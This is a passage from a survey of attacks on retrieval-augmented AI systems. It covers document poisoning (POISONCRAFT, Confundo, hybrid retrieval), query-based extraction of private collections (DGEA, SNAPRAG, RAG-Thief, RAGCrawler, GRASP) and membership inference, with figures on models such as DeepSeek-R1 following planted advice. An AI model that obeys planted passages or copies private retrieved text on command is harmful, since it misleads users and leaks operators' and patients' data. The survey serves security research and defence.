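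With Contriever fetching the top five passages, GPT-4o-mini recommended the website in 32% of its answers on NQ and 96% on HotpotQA. Shao and colleagues attribute the gap to the greater variety of NQ questions. HotpotQA was an easy target for other attacks too. Even simple planted instructions built around sample questions reached the top five for 75% of HotpotQA questions and 2% of NQ questions. PoisonedRAG, adapted to copy sample questions in place of the unknown ones, succeeded on 59% of HotpotQA questions and less than 1% of NQ questions.

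DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before it answers, followed the planted text more often than GPT-4o-mini. When the retriever fetched 20 passages per NQ question, at least one planted document appeared for 57% of questions. GPT-4o-mini recommended the site for 31% of questions and DeepSeek-R1 for 56%, so R1 followed the planted text nearly every time it received it. In one reasoning trace that Shao and colleagues print, R1 mentions the recommendation and treats it as a helpful suggestion.

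These results depend on conditions that favor the attacker. The sample and the test questions came from the same benchmark, split 20 to 80, so the attacker's guesses resembled the real questions more closely than an outsider's might. On HotpotQA, a poisoning rate of 0.5% is also about 26,200 documents. A customer can't file that many support tickets unnoticed, although someone with a script might be able to add that many pages to an open wiki.

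Poisoning also loses most of its effect when the attacker guesses the embedding model wrongly. Shao and colleagues tested documents they had tuned for Contriever against three OpenAI embedding models. Even among the top 50 passages, planted documents appeared for only 3–5% of NQ questions, compared with 69% for Contriever.

### What chunking and rewording cost the attacker

Most benchmark passages are short, so a planted text usually enters the index in one piece. Chaudhari and colleagues ensured this by keeping Phantom's passage below the retriever's passage length. An attacker who doesn't know the chunk size can't ensure that the text stays whole.

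Suppose the customer's ticket repeats a staff question about opened headphones and then claims that buyers have 90 days. If the software splits the ticket between the question and the claim, the chunk that matches the question won't contain the claim, and the chunk with the claim may not rank highly. The attack can then fail because a single chunk might not meet both of PoisonedRAG's conditions.

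Longer texts are more likely to be split between chunks. With chunks of C tokens that don't overlap, a text of L tokens at a random position in a long document is split with probability (L − 1)/C, as long as L is no greater than C. A 40-token text is split about 30% of the time with 128-token chunks. AuthChain's texts averaged 115 words, or roughly 140 tokens, in Hu and colleagues' tests, so a 128-token limit always splits a text of that length.

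Hu and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG, AuthChain and two other attacks under these conditions. They hid one planted text in a longer, ordinary-looking document, split documents into 128-token chunks and retrieved the top three chunks. They chose this chunk size and number of chunks because those settings gave the most accurate answers on a validation set. When Llama3-8b answered questions about the Harry Potter books, AuthChain was the most successful of the four attacks, at 54%. It averaged 78–87% in Chang and colleagues' own tests. The two papers used different questions, retrievers and models, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to chunking.

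Hu and colleagues report that the earlier attacks lost another 40–50% of their success when the questions were reworded. This conflicts with Chang and colleagues' finding that paraphrasing changed AuthChain's success rate by no more than six percentage points. Hu and colleagues fetched fewer passages and were testing AuthChain as a rival to their own method, so their estimate needs independent confirmation. POISONCRAFT doesn't depend on a question's exact wording. When Shao and colleagues paraphrased the NQ questions, its success rate rose from 32% to 33% with the Contriever retriever and fell from 15% to 12% with SimCSE.

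#### How Confundo trains its text generator

Hu and colleagues designed Confundo for an attacker who chooses the target question but knows nothing about the system and can't query it. They took a small language model, Qwen3-0.6b, and trained it to write the planted texts. The model writes candidate texts for each question, and a program scores every candidate:

R = R_ret + R_gen + R_lex + R_ppl

- R_ret measures how well the text matches the question, both in shared words and in average cosine similarity across three public embedding models.
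- R_gen is 1 if a stand-in language model gives the false answer after reading the text alone, and 0 if it doesn't.
- R_lex repeats those two measurements on paraphrases of the question and takes the average.
- R_ppl penalises text whose words are hard to predict, which is a common sign of machine-made gibberish.

To imitate chunking, the program also cuts the text at a random point, scores both pieces and keeps the higher score. Training then makes the generator more likely to write texts like the ones that scored well, so it learns to write text that still works after a cut. In one published example, each of three short sentences names the false answer.

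With Llama3-8b and the Harry Potter questions, one Confundo text averaging 31 words succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 54% for AuthChain. Rewording the questions reduced Confundo's success by 7%. When Hu and colleagues trained Confundo without pipeline optimisation, the part that prepares the text for real document processing, its success rate fell by 29 points to 59%.

Confundo's success rate stayed between 86% and 92% across the language models tested, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though its stand-in model was tiny. Its generator succeeded on 74% of questions about news articles that it had not seen in training, compared with 83% of those it had. Larger chunks reduced its success slightly because they surround a short planted text with more ordinary material.

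### Adding keyword search

Many search systems combine embeddings with a keyword method such as BM25, which ranks a document by how often it uses the words in the question and gives rare words more weight. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested whether this hybrid retrieval stops poisoned documents. His system scored each document d for a question q as

score(q, d) = α v(q, d) + (1 − α) b(q, d)

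where v is the embedding score and b is the keyword score, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With α at 0.5, a planted text that scores 1 on embeddings but 0.1 on keywords gets 0.55. A genuine page that scores 0.8 and 0.9 gets 0.85 and ranks above it.

Thornton's attack uses a pair of documents. One is mostly legitimate text that leads towards the subject of the attack, and the other contains the harmful advice, such as how to switch off login checks. He counted an attack as an overall success only if the retriever fetched both documents for the target question and the pair stayed hidden, appearing for fewer than 30% of harmless questions.

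The main collection held 67,941 posts from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site for security specialists. When Thornton tuned the documents for embeddings and the system searched by embeddings alone, the retriever fetched both documents in 19 of 50 attacks (38%), but only 3 of the 50 (6%) succeeded overall. With hybrid retrieval, at α values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the retriever never fetched both. Adding keywords to the documents didn't help in any of 25 configurations.

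Tuning the documents for embeddings and keywords together helped. The retriever fetched both documents in all 25 of these attacks. The overall success rate was 20% at an α of 0.7, 36% at 0.5 and 44% at 0.3.

Thornton concludes that hybrid retrieval makes attacks significantly harder, but he bases this on comparing two different measures. The original 38% counts only retrieval, while the 20–44% also requires the documents to stay hidden. The combined attack on hybrid retrieval had a retrieval rate of 100%, compared with 38% for the original attack on embeddings, and an overall success rate of 20–44%, compared with 6%. The combined attack also had an easier target, a sample of 2,000 posts, or about 3% of the full collection. Thornton doesn't report testing it against embedding search or the full collection. His experiments therefore show that hybrid retrieval stops attackers who ignore keywords,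 but not how much it hinders attackers who expect it.

Confundo's results suggest that keyword matching may not hinder poisoned texts much. Hu and colleagues included shared words in their scoring, and both BM25 and an open-source hybrid search engine retrieved Confundo's texts almost every time. Thornton recommends an α of 0.5 or lower, which gives keywords at least half the weight, but his combined attack did best at those settings because an attacker can match keywords by copying words from the question.

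#### The collection itself matters

On a collection of Wikipedia articles, Thornton reports an overall success rate of 0% under every retrieval setting and describes the collection itself as the defence. The retriever fetched both planted documents in all 25 attacks, but it also fetched them for at least 92% of harmless questions on average, so none of the attacks counted as hidden. Thornton attributes this to security terms standing out in a general encyclopedia but blending in on a security site. The Wikipedia result would still suit an attacker who only wants false advice to reach as many people as possible.

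Thornton also tested three scenarios on 156,777 documents from a network security company. Planted documents that he had tuned for other collections failed in all three. New ones that he tuned with the company system's embedding model ranked first or second each time. Three scenarios are too few to establish a success rate, but the pattern matches POISONCRAFT's trouble with unfamiliar embedding models.

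Thornton tested the language models separately by putting both planted documents directly into the prompt beside five harmless ones. The attack succeeded in 7 of 15 scenarios with GPT-5.3, 8 with GPT-4o, 9 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 with Llama 4. A program counted successes partly by looking for words from the planted text, so an answer that repeated the planted advice to warn against it could count as a success. A second model, acting as a judge, found safety violations in 13 of GPT-4o's 15 answers but only 1 of Claude's, so the 9 successes against Claude probably overstate the harm.

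### Why the success rates don't line up

The table covers the four studies that measured attacks without a trigger word. Where a cell gives two figures for Shao and colleagues, the first is for NQ and the second is for HotpotQA.

| Study | What the attacker knows | Documents planted | Collection size | Retriever | Chunking | Model | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tan and colleagues | Retriever | 5 | NQ, size not given | Contriever | None described | Vicuna-13B; Claude 3 Haiku | 58%; 3% |
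| Shao and colleagues | Retriever, similar questions | About 13,400; 26,200 | 2.7 million; 5.2 million | Contriever | None described | GPT-4o-mini | 32%; 96% |
| Hu and colleagues | Target question | 1 | Not given | bge-small-en-v1.5 | 128 tokens | Llama3-8b | 88% |
| Thornton, embedding attack | Target question, embedding model | 2 | 67,941 | Embeddings; hybrid | None described | None | 6%; 0% |
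| Thornton, combined attack | Target question, embedding model | 2 | 2,000 | Hybrid | None described | None | 20–44% |

The last column counts different events. For Tan and colleagues a success is an unsafe response, for Shao and colleagues a recommended link, and for Hu and colleagues a particular false answer. Thornton's figures count documents that the retriever fetched and that stayed hidden, before any language model had read them. His figures would be even lower if a language model then ignored some of those documents.

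The attackers' resources differ just as much. Confundo's attacker reached 88% with a single short text, but had chosen the question in advance. POISONCRAFT's attacker had not chosen the question, and planted one document for every 200 honest ones. None of the four studies combined unknown questions with deliberate chunking of uploads, the conditions facing a stranger who files one support ticket and hopes it is retrieved.

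## How can someone who only asks questions copy the collection?

An attacker who can't add documents can still copy a collection a few paragraphs at a time by asking questions that fetch different chunks and saving what the model repeats.

### The two parts of an extraction query

*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compares six extraction attacks under the same conditions. It divides an extraction query into information, which steers retrieval to one region of the collection, and a command, which tells the model to reproduce the retrieved text. To get the shop's warehouse notes, an attacker might write a sentence about night shifts and then ask for a full copy of the background material.

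To copy the collection, an attacker needs the retriever to fetch new passages and the model to repeat them word for word, and either step can fail on its own. A well-targeted question may fetch a private note that the model only summarises. The model may also repeat its passages exactly while the retriever keeps fetching the same five passages.

Most attackers keep one command and vary the information. Qi and colleagues tested four kinds of command. Detailed step-by-step copying instructions worked most often, followed by role-play and then a plain request to repeat the context. Commands that began by telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions worked least often, because that wording tends to trigger the model's safety training.

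The first attacks of this kind used fixed lists of questions. *SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026) describes two from 2024. Zeng and colleagues took pieces of text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and added a copying command to each. Zhenting Qi and colleagues (not the Qi cited for the benchmark) did the same with questions from WikiQA, a public question set. Both attacks got systems to reveal passages they had retrieved. But the attacker couldn't adjust the questions in response to the answers, so many questions fetched chunks that earlier ones had already exposed.

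### How many questions would random fetching take?

Suppose a collection holds N chunks and each question fetches k of them at random. One question misses a particular chunk with probability 1 − k/N, and T questions all miss it with probability (1 − k/N)^T. The expected share of the collection that the attacker has fetched after T questions is therefore

coverage = 1 − (1 − k/N)^T

If the collection has 10,000 chunks and each question returns five, an attacker asking random questions needs about 1,386 of them to fetch half the collection. Without repeated chunks, 1,000 would be enough. Repeats become more common as the attack goes on, because the attacker already has more of the collection. Fetching 90% takes about 4,600 questions, compared with 1,800 without repeats.

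Copying half of a collection takes roughly 0.69 × N/k random questions, where N is the number of chunks in the collection and k is the number retrieved per question, so the number of questions grows in proportion to the collection. With a million chunks and five retrieved per question, copying half would take about 139,000 questions. An operator who raises k to give the model more context also makes copying faster.

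Real retrieval returns some chunks far more often than others. The shop might have 300 tickets about returns and a single note about warehouse shifts. Questions about returns keep fetching the same few best-matching tickets, and the note appears only if someone asks about something close to it. A chunk with many near-duplicates may hardly ever appear, because some of those duplicates rank above it for almost any question.

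The attacker's own queries add to the repetition. Qi and colleagues found that when a language model is repeatedly asked for a random sentence, its sentences are so similar that they retrieve overlapping chunks. Strings of random tokens vary more, but they are so unlike ordinary text that they also tend to retrieve the same items. A long copying command can increase the overlap further, because a basic retriever embeds the whole message and the fixed command makes otherwise different queries more similar.

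### Choosing the next question from earlier answers

Adaptive attacks use the recovered text to decide what to ask next. They differ mainly in how they guess where the unseen chunks are.

#### Moving away from what is already known

The Dynamic Greedy Embedding Attack (DGEA), published in 2024, searches the embedding space for a point far from every chunk recovered so far. It then swaps tokens in the query until the query's embedding is close to that point.

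In the headphone example, suppose the attacker has recovered document A, at (0.8, 0.6), and document B, at (0.6, 0.8). The direction farthest from both is about (−0.71, −0.71). A query pointing that way scores −0.99 with A and B but −0.71 with C, the warehouse note. C is a poor match, but it ranks first, and a plain top-k retriever returns the k highest-scoring chunks however low their scores are.

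DGEA relies on knowing the target's embedding model. When Qi and colleagues gave the attacker and the retriever different models, the attack fetched far fewer new emails from a collection belonging to the energy company Enron. A gibberish query that is far from known text under one model may be close to it under another.

SNAPRAG also moves away from known text, but it needs no knowledge of the target's embedding model. The attacker takes a recovered chunk and changes some of its tokens, using a public embedding model on their own computer to find a text T that minimises

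(1/|E|) Σ cos(T, e)

E contains the embeddings of the original chunk and of the queries already generated from it. The attack uses HotFlip to swap tokens, as PoisonedRAG does, but the swaps move a question away from known text.

The attacker's program first tests how different the altered text can be from the original chunk. It then tries to produce six versions at evenly spaced levels of similarity to the chunk, making each one different from those before it. It sends the least similar versions first and skips any that closely resemble a query it has already sent. Every query starts as a piece of the collection, so it usually stays somewhat related to the subject.

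#### Continuing the recovered text

RAG-Thief, also published as CopyBreakRAG, exploits the way software cuts documents into chunks. If a recovered chunk ends halfway through an account of a refund dispute, the next chunk probably continues the account. The attacker's language model writes a plausible continuation and uses it as the next query, which may be close enough in meaning to the real continuation to retrieve it. It can work backwards from the start of a chunk in the same way. The version in the benchmark also sends unrelated sentences at intervals to find new parts of the collection.

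Continuations can drift to topics the collection doesn't cover. If a ticket blames a courier for a late refund, the attacker's model may go on to write about the courier's rules, which aren't in the shop's collection. *Connect the Dots* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this drift as the main weakness of the approach.

#### Following topics

Pirates of the RAG (PirateRAG) keeps a list of topic words called anchors, scores their relevance, and has a language model write queries around them. Anchors keep the questions on subjects the collection covers. But an attacker who takes each new anchor from the latest answer may stay on one topic. After learning the cause of a headphone fault, for example, the attacker may keep asking about causes and never retrieve the repair instructions.

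RAGCrawler, an attack designed by Yao and colleagues, builds a knowledge graph from the answers it receives. After each answer, the attacker's language model extracts entities, such as products and faults, and the relations between them, and adds these to the graph. The attacker then looks for gaps. Suppose the graph contains 40 headphone models, 36 of which have one known fault each. A model with no recorded fault then has a gap score of 36/40, or 0.9, for the fault relation. A high score suggests that the collection holds an answer the attacker hasn't seen, so the next question asks about that model's faults.

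The attacker also has to choose which entity to ask about. One part of its score is

average growth + c √(log M / (n + 1))

where n is the number of times the attacker has already chosen the entity, M is the total number of choices so far, and c sets the size of the bonus. The first term favours entities whose earlier questions added a lot to the graph. The second favours entities the attacker has seldom tried.

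Yao and colleagues also analyse an idealised attacker who always asks the question expected to return the most new documents. They prove that this attacker's expected coverage is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best possible strategy would achieve with the same number of questions. A real attacker can't calculate how many new documents to expect without seeing the collection. RAGCrawler estimates this from the growth of the graph, so the guarantee doesn't apply to RAGCrawler.

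### Copying the meaning without the wording

Neither RAGCrawler nor an earlier attack, IKEA, tells the model to copy anything. IKEA's questions look like those of an ordinary curious user. The attack starts from varied topic anchors related to the collection's subject, then lowers the weight of anchors that produce nothing useful and raises the weight of successful ones and their neighbours. The model answers in its own words, and the attacker collects the facts.

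This is enough for a competitor who wants the shop's troubleshooting knowledge, but less useful to someone who needs the exact text of a contract or a medical note. A measure that counts copied wording will record almost no theft, even if the answers reveal most of the facts.

Yao and colleagues measured the share of documents that the retriever fetched for questions the system answered. They took 1,000 documents from each of four collections, three of scientific or medical literature and one of patients' exchanges with doctors. Llama 3.1 8B, Command R7B, Phi-4 and GPT-4o-mini answered the questions, and the retriever fetched ten documents for each question. After 1,000 questions, RAGCrawler had reached 66.8% of the documents on average, IKEA 46.1% and RAG-Thief 9.6%.

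The averages combine very different results from different collections. RAGCrawler needed 568 questions to reach 70% of the patient exchanges and 4,040 to reach 70% of TREC-COVID, a set of coronavirus research papers. Random fetching would take about 120 in either case. On TREC-COVID, raising the number of documents per question from 5 to 20 increased coverage after 1,000 questions from about 28% to over 60%. Changing the retriever from BGE to GTE, another public embedding model, increased coverage from 49% to 77% with Llama 3.1 8B.

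This measure can overstate what the attacker learned, because it counts a fetched document even if the answer used only one detail from it. Yao and colleagues tested how useful the stolen material was by building substitute assistants from it. Those built from the material RAGCrawler collected answered 38–53% of a set of test questions. IKEA reached 51% of SciDocs, a collection of scientific papers, but the substitute built from the answers it collected responded to under 2% of the questions.

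Coşğun and colleagues ran RAGCrawler against five other targets and also measured how much of the documents' wording it recovered. It reached 38–84% of the documents with 1,000 questions, but the answers it received reproduced the text of at most 1% of them.

### What was fetched and what was repeated

The main measures of extraction can give very different impressions of the same attack. Suppose an attacker sends 200 questions to a collection of 10,000 chunks, and each question fetches five. The retriever has filled 1,000 places. If 600 different chunks appeared in them, and the model copied 500 of those well enough to count, the results would be:

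| Measure | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New chunks per place filled | 600 / 1,000 | 60% |
| New, copied chunks per place filled | 500 / 1,000 | 50% |
| Coverage of the collection | 600 / 10,000 | 6% |
| Extraction rate | 500 / 10,000 | 5% |

The benchmark reports the kind of figure shown in the first two rows, which indicates how efficiently an attack uses its questions. The benchmark's four collections contain medical exchanges, Enron emails, Harry Potter text and Pokémon descriptions. The table below gives the average share of fetched items that were new when no defences were added. For the last column, Qi and colleagues modified each attack so that each new query also had to differ from earlier ones.

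| Attack | How the attacker steers retrieval | New items, original attack | New items, more varied queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random text | A language model writes random sentences | 11.7% | 12.4% |
| Random tokens | Tokens drawn at random | 20.3% | 25.1% |
| IKEA | Ordinary questions about weighted topics | 24.5% | 35.5% |
| CopyBreakRAG | Continuations and new sentences | 26.5% | 27.7% |
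| Random embeddings | Tokens tuned to match the embeddings of unrelated text, such as Wikipedia's | 56.9% | 71.8% |
| DGEA | Tokens tuned to be far from recovered text | 60.9% | 67.2% |

In the example of 200 questions, random fetching would return about 952 different chunks in 1,000 retrievals, or 95%, so even DGEA wasted much of its retrieval on repeats. The method that aimed at random points in the embedding space did nearly as well as DGEA without using any recovered text, and did better once its queries had to differ from one another. An attacker can apparently gain a lot by keeping track of old queries.

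The five attacks with a copying command got the model to reproduce much of the text it received, while IKEA mostly got paraphrases. Qi and colleagues give exact figures for three attacks on two other medical collections, one in Chinese and one in Vietnamese. They measured copying with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps.

| Attack | New items, Chinese | Copying score, Chinese | New items, Vietnamese | Copying score, Vietnamese |
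| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random tokens | 15.0% | 60.7 | 7.5% | 100.0 |
| DGEA | 51.0% | 53.4 | 39.5% | 99.0 |
| IKEA | 15.8% | 0.2 | 24.2% | 2.0 |

A single success rate would not show both how many new items an attack fetches and how closely it copies their wording. On the Vietnamese collection, the random-token attack made perfect copies, but more than nine in ten of the items it fetched were repeats. IKEA fetched three times as many new items but copied almost none of their wording.

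The way an operator stores the documents also affects how much private information an attacker gets per token fetched. Fixed-length chunks with 20% overlap leaked the least, partly because the overlaps repeat text. Short records of the form "entity, relation, entity" leaked the most, because nearly every word in them carries information.

The evidence on which models copy most readily is less consistent. In the benchmark, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini reproduced more text than Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B when the query contained a copying command, which Qi and colleagues attribute to better instruction-following. Yet RAG-Thief, which also openly tells the model to copy, recovered nothing from GPT-4o-mini in any of Yao and colleagues' tests. The two groups placed their questions in different prompts, so GPT-4o-mini's refusals may depend more on the wording than on the model.

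### How much did SNAPRAG recover?

Coşğun and colleagues attacked five systems, each with a collection of 1,000 documents. The systems used small models to generate answers (Llama 3.2 3B, Phi-3.5-mini and Llama 3.1 8B). They counted a document as recovered if its ROUGE-L score against some stolen chunk was above 0.5. For two texts of equal length, that means more than half the words match in order, so a recovered document could still have substantial errors.

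SNAPRAG recovered 96.9% of SciDocs, its best result, and 92.1% of TREC-COVID after 1,000 questions each. After 2,000 questions, it had recovered 79.3% of Neural Bridge (a mixed collection of passages), 69.7% of a biomedical set and 68.5% of a set from Wikipedia. It beat the stronger of RAG-Thief and PirateRAG by 7.7 to 19.9 percentage points. The systems in these tests had no filter, but with a content filter added, SNAPRAG still recovered between 50.7% and 96.3%.

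The 96.9% is less surprising given the size of the collection. At ten documents per question, 1,000 questions retrieve 10,000 documents, counting repeats, or an average of ten retrievals for every document in the collection. The table compares how many questions SNAPRAG needed to recover half of each collection with how many the coverage formula predicts for random fetching.

| Collection | Documents per question | Random fetching, by the formula | SNAPRAG | Better of the two rivals |
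| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biomedical | 3 | 231 | 997 | 1,379 (PirateRAG) |
| Wikipedia | 5 | 139 | 942 | 1,186 (RAG-Thief) |
| Neural Bridge | 5 | 139 | 453 | 798 (PirateRAG) |
| TREC-COVID | 10 | 69 | 219 | 259 (RAG-Thief) |
| SciDocs | 10 | 69 | 208 | 411 (RAG-Thief) |

SNAPRAG needed about three to seven times as many questions as random fetching would. On Neural Bridge, most of that gap probably comes from fetching the same documents repeatedly. Copying errors explain little of it: when Coşğun and colleagues gave the attack the exact documents the retriever had fetched, it still needed 412 questions, down from 453.

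SNAPRAG's reported saving in questions of "up to 6.77×" is relative to PirateRAG on SciDocs, where PirateRAG needed 1,409 questions. Compared with the better rival on each target, SNAPRAG's saving was 1.18× to 1.98×. Part of this advantage came from its copying command. With that command, PirateRAG needed only 855 questions on Wikipedia, fewer than SNAPRAG's 942. On Neural Bridge, however, PirateRAG did much worse with the command and failed to recover half the collection within 10,000 questions.

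SNAPRAG needs fewer questions than RAG-Thief but more computing time. In a separate set of measurements, SNAPRAG took 214 questions and about 22 hours to recover half of SciDocs, while RAG-Thief took 466 questions and about nine hours. SNAPRAG spent much of that time preparing queries it hadn't yet sent. At current prices for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, the target system's share of the work would cost about $7 to $12 per collection, based on token counts from the small models. Coşğun and colleagues didn't test whether GPT-6 Sol would copy the text.

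The ranking of the attacks is uncertain because different groups get very different results from the same attack. Yao and colleagues found that RAG-Thief reached 13% of TREC-COVID and 5% of SciDocs in 1,000 questions. Coşğun and colleagues reported 86% and 79%, although both groups used 1,000-document samples, Llama 3.1 8B, a retriever from the BGE family and ten documents per question. RAGCrawler also did better in Coşğun and colleagues' tests, reaching 73% and 84%, compared with 49% and 66% in its designers' paper. The attacker's language model explains some of the variation. When Yao and colleagues switched that model to Qwen2.5-7B, RAG-Thief's coverage of TREC-COVID rose from 13% to 27%. Differences in code, prompts and sampled documents may explain the rest.

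Most of these figures come from collections of 1,000 documents, but a company's collection might hold a million chunks. Yao and colleagues argue that RAGCrawler scales because the language-model work for each question doesn't grow with the collection. But the number of questions does grow, so copying half of a million chunks would take a very long time even with random fetching, assuming the operator allowed one user to send that many queries. An attacker who wants only one customer's records or one product's designs has a much smaller task.

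### Collections stored as graphs

Some systems store knowledge as a graph of entities and relations, built from the original documents. The shop's graph might record that Dana approves large refunds and that Lee orders stock. When someone asks about Dana, the system fetches a table of relevant entities and relations and gives it to the model.

In *Graphs Don't Stay Secret*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) designed an attack called GRASP that aims to recover all the relations of one named entity. The attacker names the entity in a harmless request for advice to steer retrieval, then presents the extraction as a routine task of sorting relation records, without openly asking the system to reveal its context. In later queries, the attacker excludes relations already found and tries other subjects or relation types.

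Relations are hard to copy correctly because a model given the two records above may produce the false statement that Dana orders stock, which combines real names with a real relation. GRASP reduces such errors by having the model give each relation its own number, which helps keep the records separate. With GPT-4o-mini, precision (the share of relations in the output that were real) was 64.9% with the numbers and 34.4% without them.

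The attack decides when to stop asking about a target by estimating how many new relations the next question will reveal. It divides the number of relations that appeared exactly once in its recent answers by the number of those answers. If only one relation appeared exactly once in the last five answers, the attacker can expect about 1/5, or 0.2, new relations from the next question. GRASP stops when this estimate falls below 0.3.

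Song and colleagues built a graph from 5,000 Enron emails with Microsoft's GraphRAG software and picked 50 entities as targets. They allowed up to ten questions per target, and the system's standing instructions forbade the model to disclose the graph. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision P with recall R, the share of real relations that the attack recovered:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

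A relation counted only if both entities, its type and its direction were right. GRASP scored 65.6 with GPT-4o-mini, 71.2 with GPT-5-mini, 73.3 with Qwen3 30B and 82.9 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Song and colleagues suggest that more capable models do the sorting task more accurately, which helps the attacker.

GRASP achieved most of its performance with the first few questions. With only three per target, it scored 63.2 against GPT-4o-mini. Raising the limit to ten increased recall from 58.1% to 66.4% but lowered precision from 69.4% to 64.9%.

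An attacker who doesn't know any names can look for them first. In a separate test, Song and colleagues sent 29 probing questions, each with a sentence on a random topic and a request to list entities. The answers produced 779 candidate names, of which 700 were real entities in the graph. Running GRASP on the candidates gave an F1 of 54.9. At ten questions per candidate, however, covering all 779 would take 7,790 questions. On a larger graph, with more than 50,000 emails, the attack's score against GPT-4o-mini also fell from 65.6 to 52.7.

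The 50 original targets had 634 relations between them, and GRASP recovered 54.1% of these from GPT-4o-mini. The best of the other attacks, which Song and colleagues had adapted to graphs, recovered 35.0%. Every attack missed the same 191 relations, about 30% of the total. Most of these rarely appeared among the ten relations the system fetched per question, often because they were minor links of an entity with many connections. To extract them, the attacker would need a question that brings them into the top ten, because the model can only repeat relations it receives.

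## How can an attacker tell whether a particular document is in the collection?

An attacker who already has a copy of a document can test whether the collection contains it by asking the system between one and about thirty questions. This test, called membership inference, takes far fewer questions than an extraction attack.

Suppose an addiction clinic runs an assistant over its patients' letters. An employer has found a GP's letter referring a member of staff there, but doesn't know whether he went to the clinic. If the clinic's collection contains the letter, he probably did. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Generating Is Believing* that finding someone's record in a medical database may reveal their history of disease.

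An attacker needs no test if the assistant displays its sources. *From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026) explains that a system can show an identifiable document only if the collection contains it. The methods below are for systems that return only an answer.

### Two kinds of error

Membership inference tests whether a particular document is in the collection. The attacker turns the system's answers into a score and decides "present" if the score is above a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of present documents that the test calls present, and the false-positive rate is the share of absent documents that it calls present. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both rates.

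If a share π of the documents an attacker tests are really in the collection, the share of "present" verdicts that are correct is

π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the two rates. Suppose someone tests 1,000 letters, of which the clinic holds 20. A test with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 20% finds 19 of the 20 but also flags 196 others, so only 9% of its "present" verdicts are right. At 91% and 1%, it finds about 18 and wrongly flags about 10, so 65% are right. Results at a false-positive rate of 1% are therefore more informative than overall accuracy.

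Some studies report only the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen document in the collection scores higher than a randomly chosen document outside it. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

### Asking the system directly

The simplest method is to paste the document's text into a single question that asks whether it appears in the material the system has fetched. Anderson, Amit and Goldsteen (2024), in *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?*, tried this on patients' questions from the HealthCareMagic website and on Enron emails. They stored 8,000 texts from each source and held back 2,000. The table gives the results for the best wording they found for each model.

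| Model | Patients: true positives | Patients: false positives | Enron: true positives | Enron: false positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flan-UL2 | 100% | 61% | 100% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95% | 20% | 78% | 30% |
| Mistral 7B | 42% | 10% | 61% | 17% |

Flan-UL2 answered yes for every stored text, but mainly because it answered yes to most questions. With only a yes or no to go on, the attacker has no threshold to raise and so cannot bring the false-positive rate down to 1%.

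Anderson and colleagues then added an instruction for the model to refuse such questions. On the patients' texts, Llama's true-positive rate fell from 95% to 9%. Flan-UL2's fell only to 67%, while its false-positive rate dropped from 61% to 2%, which made its answers more useful to an attacker. In the example of 1,000 letters, the share of "present" verdicts that are correct would rise from 3% to about 41%.

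### Comparing the answer with the document

Li and colleagues designed S2MIA, which sends the system the first part of the document and measures how closely the answer resembles the document. It scores resemblance with BLEU, which counts short runs of words that two texts share. It combines this score with how predictable the answer's words were to the model, which requires probabilities that many systems don't reveal. Without those probabilities, the AUC on Natural Questions fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

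With them, the AUC was 0.77–0.89 on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, another public question set, across five models ranging from Llama 2 7B to GPT-3.5. Four older tests scored 0.49–0.58. They were designed to detect training data by checking for signs that a model has memorised a text, but a RAG system's model hasn't been trained on the documents in the system's collection.

S2MIA would probably work less well for an outsider than it did in these experiments. Li and colleagues set the thresholds using 1,000 texts they knew were stored and 1,000 they knew were not, but an outsider rarely has confirmed examples of stored texts. They also claim in the abstract that the attack escapes three defences, but their results contradict this. Rewriting the questions cut the AUC to 0.51–0.61, and telling the model to summarise instead of repeating text cut it to 0.49–0.60.

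### Restoring hidden words

In *Mask-based Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Liu, Zhang and Long (2024) hide some of the document's words and ask the system to fill in the blanks. The attacker needs the document, one question to the system, and a small language model that chooses which words to hide.

If the referral letter says that the man drinks two litres of cider a day, "cider" is a better word to hide than "day", which anyone could guess. The small model ranks its guesses for each word, and the attacker hides the words that rank lowest among those guesses. The method spreads the blanks through the document and avoids hiding neighbouring words, because models confuse adjacent blanks. It also allows for spelling mistakes, which a model tends to correct even when it has the original text.

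The attacker concludes that the document is in the collection if the system restores more than a set share of the blanks. On HealthCareMagic texts, the system restored about 90% of the blanks on average when the document was in the collection and 20% when it wasn't.

### Questions that only the document answers

A long passage full of blanks does not look like an ordinary question, so Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025) proposed the Interrogation Attack in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. GPT-4o writes a one-line description of the document and 30 yes-or-no questions about its details. The attacker puts the description before each question to help the retriever find the document. The attacker also gives GPT-4o-mini the document and uses its answers to the same questions as an answer key.

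The score over n questions is

S = (correct answers − λ × "I don't know" answers) / n

where λ sets the penalty for not knowing. With λ at 1, a system that gets 24 of 30 right and admits ignorance on two scores 0.73. One that gets 10 right and doesn't know 14 scores −0.13. The attacker also needs similar documents known to be absent, to set the threshold. A text of two or three lines may not contain enough detail for 30 questions. For longer ones, the attack cost less than two cents per document at January 2025 prices.

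Naseh and colleagues compared the four methods on three collections, NFCorpus (a medical collection), TREC-COVID and SciDocs. For each, they tested 1,000 documents that were present and 1,000 that were absent. GPT-4o reworded every question before it went to the four answering models, which had 2 to 14 billion parameters. They separately ran the attack questions through two detectors, GPT-4o with a few examples of suspicious questions and a commercial filter called Lakera Guard. The ranges cover all the models and collections.

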